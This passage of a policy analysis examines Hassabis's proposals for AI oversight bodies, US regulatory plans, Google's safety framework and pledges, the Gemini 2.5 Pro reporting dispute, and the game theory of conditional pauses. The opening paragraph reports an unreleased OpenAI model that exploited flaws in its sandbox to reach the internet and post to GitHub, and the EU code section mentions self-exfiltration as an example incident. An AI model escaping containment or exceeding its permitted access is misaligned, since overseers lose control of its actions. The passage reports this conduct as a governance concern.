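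A review before release also doesn't cover what a model does inside a lab before then. In July OpenAI described an unreleased model given conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. The model spent an hour finding flaws in the environment meant to keep it off the internet, then used them to post its results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Hassabis's body might not have reviewed that model until months later. Thomas would require tests for models that only a company's own staff use, and Nguyen and colleagues want labs to promise access to such models for several years at a time.

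Even with full access, the testers might not know how to interpret a result. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a certificate means less once the developer has changed the system. They would rather certify a lab's processes and keep monitoring them. This is closer to Google's annual audits than to Hassabis's pass mark, although they would not let each lab write its own rules.

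The body could also become a security risk. It would have access to unreleased models from every frontier lab and a growing file of their worst weaknesses, making it one of the most attractive targets in the world for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want rules for classified findings in place before there are any.

### Why would China comply?

Hassabis would apply the rules to every frontier model in the US market, whatever its country of origin. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests. Kahn suggests that other countries might also come to rely on the American tests, as many drug regulators rely on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. But a government that built a model for its own army would not care about selling it in the United States.

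Open models are harder to regulate because anyone can download them. Their developers have no reason to submit them for testing, so Thomas would put the duty on American companies that use them. Companies could deploy only open models listed on a public register as having passed, and would first have to declare that they had not weakened the models' safeguards. Cloud providers could not offer uncertified foreign models. Thomas admits that a determined individual would still get one, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

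This is a reasonable answer for an American bank that wants to use a Chinese model. But it does little about the danger Hassabis described to Axios, because people planning attacks will not consult the register. He warned that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

Chinese labs would also have little reason to join a slowdown. Thomas would give foreign firms no vote and no board seat, partly because foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. If the board asked everyone to slow down, Moonshot or DeepSeek would be following a request from a body run by Americans, including their competitors. Nguyen and colleagues expect even allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept such a body as the judge of international standards, and suggest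 reserving seats for allied governments.

Some critics think the rules would help China. Three days after the essay appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed the narrowing gap between the US and China partly on American calls for government approval of models. Sacks still preferred Hassabis's idea to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

### From the Treasury's plan to a private one

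People who rarely agree welcomed the essay. Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, Microsoft's chief executive praised it, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". Then, on 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Claims Journal reported that it was still unclear what tests the regulator would use or who would pay for it. The SEC was also an odd choice of supervisor. It has more experience with self-regulatory organisations than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and clearances to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. CAISI has more of that expertise, but its director resigned that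 month after about three months in the job.

Hassabis had briefed the administration before he published his proposal, so he may have influenced the government's plan. But Thomas and Google had each proposed a body like FINRA for AI before July, and the Bloomberg report describes the government's plan only as broadly in line with Hassabis's.

The White House drafted an executive order, which then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. The Chinese financial journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts draw on the same report by *The Information*, and both explanations could be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on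 standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were in talks by 13 September. Two days later OpenAI confirmed the talks and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. That statement is stronger evidence of his influence than any available for the international bodies, because it comes from one of the companies involved.

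Amodei had just called for a slower pace of AI development, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, while Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez wrote that the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

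### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four tasks for it:

- support tests by outsiders before a model's release
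- set rules for how labs report safety and security incidents
- work out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted the authority to do more. The group's list of possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. It did not expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although Hassabis had wanted the rules to apply to both open and closed models.

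The authority would keep much of the technical work in Hassabis's framework but lose the federal oversight. FINRA can discipline a brokerage because firms must belong to it and the law backs its rules. With no supervising agency, the authority could set a standard but could not keep a model off the US market. It would also struggle to coordinate a slowdown, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas thinks Congress would need to create an exception for cooperation on safety. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements between companies, but that would involve the government again.

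The three companies had already founded a similar body with Microsoft, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also works on safety standards. One person involved in its work doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told *The Information* that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies just to have an answer to public concern. Stan reports that Bill Gates thought self-regulation was not enough for AI. Supporters had little answer to these criticisms because the authority's enforcement powers were still undecided.

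### The position in December 2026

Congress was moving in another direction. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits and report incidents. They wanted uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House was slow to act on AI in general. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

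According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious proposals by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
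- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from three members of the House. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

These bills are closer to Amodei's FAA model than to Hassabis's FINRA model, because a government department would make the decisions. None had become law, and any could still change a great deal or fail.

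Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. The White House's SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Google's June paper also made outside audits the first step, but here the White House set the deadline for the labs directly, without going through a self-regulatory body.

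Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted his standards body to be working within months, ideally "before year-end". With less than four weeks of the year left, neither a law nor an executive order had authorised the federally supervised version. The three companies do not appear to have announced the launch of their private authority, which could still slip into 2027 under their own timetable.

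## Do the proposals commit Google to anything?

None of Google's safety policies, public pledges or known legal duties requires it to join, fund or obey the kind of international institution Hassabis proposed. Google can rewrite its safety policy, and its promises to governments are voluntary. Its firmest duties come from laws in the European Union and California, which apply regardless of Hassabis's proposals.

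### Four levels of commitment

Statements about AI safety bind a company to very different degrees. The easiest way to compare them is to ask who could release Google from each one and what would happen if Google ignored it.

- An executive's opinion binds nobody. Hassabis can change his mind, and Google can disagree with him.
- A company policy tells staff what to do, but the company can rewrite it.
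- A public pledge to governments can cost a company its reputation if it breaks its word, though no court will enforce the pledge.
- A legal duty comes with penalties, and the company cannot remove it by itself.

Everything Hassabis has said about a CERN, an IAEA or a UN for AI is opinion. His 2026 framework is detailed, but it is also opinion, because he describes what labs in general should do and promises nothing on Google's behalf. At Davos he agreed only to advocate a pause, so even if every other company had accepted one, he would not have been committed to anything further.

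A company policy is firmer than a proposal, but the company can withdraw it. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise on 4 February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change.

### Google's own safety policy

Google's main policy on dangerous AI is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra testing and safeguards. Most of it concerns "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. A model would reach one of these levels if it gave people with modest resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to cause severe additional harm. It would reach another if it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same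 cost. If a model reaches a level, Google's staff must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before a general release.

Google also writes in the policy that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the Google DeepMind post that introduced an earlier version, called security a "collective-action problem". Hassabis uses the same reasoning to call for international institutions. It is sound as far as it goes, since the public is hardly safer if one lab guards its models perfectly and another lets a similar model leak.

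In the policy, however, the reasoning also loosens Google's own obligations. Google may accept lower security than it recommends if it matches what other labs apply to similar models. In deciding whether a release is safe enough, it may also consider whether a rival already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards. Each decision is defensible, since one more copy of a widely available ability adds little danger, but if every lab reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

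Google's promise to inform governments is narrow. If it decides that a model has reached a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this would make frontier AI safer. Google judges whether these conditions are met. It "may also consider" telling other outside organisations. It does not name an international body in the policy, although Lewis Ho and Joslyn Barnhart, who helped develop version 2.0, had led the 2023 paper on international institutions.

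The policy also contains little that would lead to a pause. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it might put "deployment or further development on hold" until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.1 does not repeat that sentence. Google now needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold, and in some cases before its own staff use the model for risky work. It can keep developing the model as long as it considers the security good enough.

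In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the new version's lower warning thresholds and stronger security, but finds the governance section thin because Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. Version 2.0 had at least named the councils that would review such decisions.

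Google sometimes holds back a model without waiting for others to act. On 30 September 2026 it said it would not release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google could lose customers to a rival in the meantime, a bigger risk than any of Hassabis's remarks carried. But it had already built the model, and it can end the restriction whenever it likes.

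### What Google has promised governments

Google was one of the 16 companies that made pledges at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the pledges as "voluntary". Each company promised to publish a safety framework, with its thresholds for intolerable risk, by the Paris summit of February 2025. The companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot reduce the risk enough.

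That promise is stronger than Hassabis's offer at Davos in one important way, because it does not depend on what anyone else does. If Google found that a model posed an intolerable risk, it would have to stop even if OpenAI and DeepSeek carried on. But Google chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

The companies made one provision for a future treaty, saying that their thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google has therefore said, in effect, that its thresholds should match any treaty on dangerous AI that the United States joins. The clause has little effect as long as the US government rejects global governance of AI.

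Google also lets government institutes test its models by agreement. Google DeepMind has worked with Britain's AI Security Institute for several years, and in December 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding on joint safety research. Such memoranda normally record intentions and create no legal duties. In the United States, model reviews under the executive order of June 2026 are also voluntary. Either arrangement could one day supply tests to an IAEA-style body, but neither gives such a body authority over Google.

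### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 tested the Seoul pledge. Google released the model on 25 March and said it beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally reports its safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model was ready for full production. But TIME reported that, days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

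On 9 April Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a short model card a week later, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six pages long by one journalist's count and eight by another's, and it did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. This document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

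Sixty British members of parliament and peers signed an open letter about the release, which the campaign group PauseAI published on 29 August. They called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. They wanted three things from the company:

- to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label it carries
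- to publish safety reports for future models on a fixed timetable
- to name every government agency and outside group that tests a model, and say when they tested it

Google DeepMind rejected the accusation. "We're fulfilling our public commitments," a spokesperson said, adding that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the public release. Google named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

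The complaint is stronger for some promises than for others. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accuses Google of breaking the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. Google says it did assess them. The companies had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and had set a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks but not for reports on individual models. On this point, Google behaved badly by the summit's standards but did not clearly break its promise.

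The other accusation is much harder to answer. The companies had promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models. Google could have kept this promise with one sentence saying that no government institute had tested the model before release. Journalists asked about it in April, and Google answered at the end of August.

Other companies did no better. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, said the group had picked Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. He concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working". The companies and governments in Seoul had not appointed anyone to decide whether a company had kept its promises, so Google and the lawmakers could each keep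 saying they were right.

Google's later reporting looks more thorough. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, dated October 2026, has sections on independent outside testing and on how the model compares with the thresholds in the company's policy.

### What the law adds

Google has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Google may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but it would then have to prove its compliance by other means and could expect more requests for information.

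Under the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they find its risks acceptable. This covers development, where Google's own policy is weakest. Each company defines acceptable risk for itself, but has to justify its definition to the EU's AI Office. It also has to report serious incidents quickly. The deadline is five days if a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, for example by copying itself out of the company's computers.

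The code would have made a difference in the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, because it requires a company to give the AI Office a full report on a new model by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the rest. Google's first short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on the sixteenth working day. But the report goes to the regulator, and companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks, so the British lawmakers might have learned no more than they did. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, into line with the code, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

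California made part of Google's policy a legal duty from January 2026. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, about as much as Alphabet's revenue every minute and a half. Google may still change its framework if it publishes its reasons. The law gives companies some reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "aim to share" information is hard to break.

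| Document | Level | Operative words | Who can release Google from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's interviews and 2026 framework | Opinion | "I think so", on a pause | Nobody needs to |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy, partly enforceable in California | "We may change our approach over time" | Google |
| Seoul commitments | Public pledge | "commit not to develop or deploy", in the extreme | Google, at some cost to its reputation |
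| EU code of practice | Public pledge that helps show compliance with a law | "will only proceed" if risks are acceptable | Google, by withdrawing |
| EU AI Act | Legal duty | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | EU legislators and courts |

The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, mentions the international network of AI safety institutes once, as a possible source of information about risks if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose. The AI Office enforces the law of 27 countries, so Google already answers to one regulator above the national level because it sells its models in Europe. However, the office has no power to run a joint laboratory or coordinate a worldwide pause.

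### What Google asked for in Washington and Brussels

Google's lobbying gives a better idea of what the company wants than Hassabis's interviews do. In March 2025, Google sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan, which did not include a CERN or an IAEA for AI. It wanted federal rules to replace a patchwork of state laws, and public investment in research and energy. It argued that a developer should not be liable for every misuse of its model, and urged the government to fight foreign rules that hold back American companies. On safety, it favoured common technical standards that governments and industry would develop together.

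Three months later the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were pressing senators to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In June 2026 Google proposed its own industry-funded regulator for frontier models. This proposal is much closer to Hassabis's plan of the following month than to anything he had said before.

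*Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that Google first opposed the code as too harsh. When the company agreed to sign in July 2025, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, still worried that the code and the AI Act "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI" (Kroet, 2025). He objected to "steps that slow approvals", among other things.

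This fits awkwardly with Hassabis's statement at Davos six months later that a slightly slower pace might be good. A company can consistently oppose delays that apply only in Europe and favour a worldwide slowdown, and Hassabis would say that this is why he wants international rules. But Google puts its lobbying effort into opposing the European delays. Google also did not appear among the published signatories of the Paris Call in November 2026, although the Call included neither a pause nor an inspectorate and Google would have risked little by joining. It may have had legal or diplomatic reasons to stay out.

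### DeepMind's earlier attempts at outside control

DeepMind's founders had tried to put their technology under independent control long before Hassabis talked about a CERN for AGI. When they sold the company in 2014, Google agreed to an ethics board and a ban on military use. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the board control of any AGI DeepMind created. Neither company published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it was doing anything.

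In a smaller, more open experiment, DeepMind appointed an independent panel in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals. The panel published critical annual reports. It ended when Google absorbed DeepMind's health team in 2018.

DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, one of their ideas was a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and kept DeepMind as an ordinary part of Alphabet, under an ethics review run mostly by senior Google executives.

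This history suggests that Hassabis and his co-founders cared about outside control. They pursued it when few people were watching, in private negotiations that could have cost them Google's money, which is hard to explain as public relations. But they failed three times to keep control out of Google's hands, counting the lapsed military ban, even though at least the ban and the ethics board had been conditions of the sale. If Google would not let its own subsidiary become independent, it would probably be even less willing to hand AGI to an international laboratory.

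### What a conditional offer is worth

The usual complaint about Hassabis's offer to support a pause if everyone else did is that it costs him nothing. A simple example with two labs shows why that is true and why the offer can still be useful. Each lab either pauses or races, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for Lab A and then for Lab B:

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
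| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs prefer a joint pause to a joint race. But each lab gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each.

Suppose Lab A announces that it will pause if Lab B does. If Lab B races, Lab A races too and gets 1, the same as if it had made no offer. An unconditional pause would have left it with 0. If Lab B accepts and keeps its word, both get 3. As long as Lab A can see what Lab B is doing, the offer may help it and won't leave it worse off.

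But Lab B would do better still by accepting and then racing in secret. How much this matters depends on how quickly somebody would notice. If the pause lasts 12 months and labs collect points monthly, an honest lab gets 3 × 12 = 36. A cheat gets 4 a month until inspectors catch it after *d* months, then 1 a month once both labs are racing again, for a total of 4*d* + (12 − *d*) = 12 + 3*d*. Cheating scores higher than 36 only if *d* is more than eight months. Slow but reliable inspectors could therefore sustain such a pause, but not if a few months' lead let the cheat build AGI first and win everything, which is the case Hassabis is worried about.

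The labs may also dislike racing more than the table suggests. If Lab A would get only 2 from racing alone, perhaps because it fears the technology, it does better to pause when Lab B pauses, and it races only because it expects Lab B to race. A public offer to pause could then help a lot, since each lab mainly needs to believe that the other is willing. But a lab that planned to race would also want its rival to pause and could make the same offer, so Lab B would want evidence beyond Lab A's word.

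A condition that every lab must join becomes very hard to meet as the number of labs grows. Hassabis has spoken of five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs, so there might be eight in all. If each had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all eight agreeing would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In practice, each acceptance would make the next more likely, which is a good reason to make such offers in public. In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. That gave each of them some evidence about the others, but they had not agreed on what would count as slowing down.

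### Sincere or self-interested?

There is a good case that Hassabis means what he says. He described AGI as a joint scientific project years before it was a business, and he sought independent control of DeepMind. A real CERN for AGI would also take away his company's most valuable work. A sincere person in his position would still make the offer conditional, because if he stopped alone, Google might replace him and the other labs would carry on.

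On the self-interested reading, Google loses nothing when its leaders support institutions that governments are unlikely to build. The company gets credit for responsibility, and a politician who is waiting for a global agreement may be slower to pass a national law. The proposals that look achievable, such as an industry-funded standards body, would give Google a say in the rules and its competitors more paperwork. If this reading is right, Google should be more enthusiastic about distant rules than imminent ones. Its complaints about the EU code and its part in the campaign against state laws fit that pattern, but its signature on the code does not.

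Both readings can be right, because the sincere one fits Hassabis's record fairly well and the self-interested one fits Google's behaviour as a company. Google's behaviour matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on the proposals, and the company has given outsiders little to rely on.

A binding version of the offer to pause would need at least these terms:

- a list of the labs that have to join, in place of "everyone"
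- a definition of what must stop, such as training runs above a certain size
- an outside body that checks compliance, with access to the labs' computing records
- a date or a test result that ends the pause
- a penalty, such as a large deposit that a lab loses if it cheats
- the signature of somebody who can bind Alphabet, and legal permission for competitors to make the deal

To commit to an international laboratory, Google would also have to say how many chips and researchers it would contribute and whether it would stop its own work on AGI.

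Most of that requires other companies or governments to act first, but Google could now sign a contract giving Britain's AI Security Institute every new frontier model 30 days before release and the right to publish its findings. Hassabis's own framework has labs sharing their models up to 30 days before release. The contract would not need a treaty, a new agency or rivals' consent, and it would have prevented the worst part of the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute.

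### After August 2026

Hassabis could not bind Alphabet by himself. Major commitments need approval from Pichai and the board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholders' votes. But as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis ran the laboratory from day to day and could have slowed a project, moved researchers to safety work or used his position to argue against a launch.

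Since 5 August Koray Kavukcuoglu has had those powers. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind, but it is part of Alphabet, so he lacks the independence that the chair of a separate company might have. He has more time to campaign and less reason to worry that a proposal will disrupt an upcoming launch. Governments and other labs may find him a more credible advocate for that reason, but his agreement to a proposal would not mean that Google agrees to it.

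Control over safety decisions was already moving from the laboratory to the parent company. In the April version of the safety policy, "Google" replaced "Google DeepMind" as the company making the commitments. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, were to leave DeepMind in September for the Google unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move might make them more independent of the people who build the models, which the EU code encourages, but it also puts them in the same unit as the company's lobbyists. After the move, they no longer work in the organisation that Hassabis chairs, and he would need Pichai's agreement to commit Google to any of his proposals.
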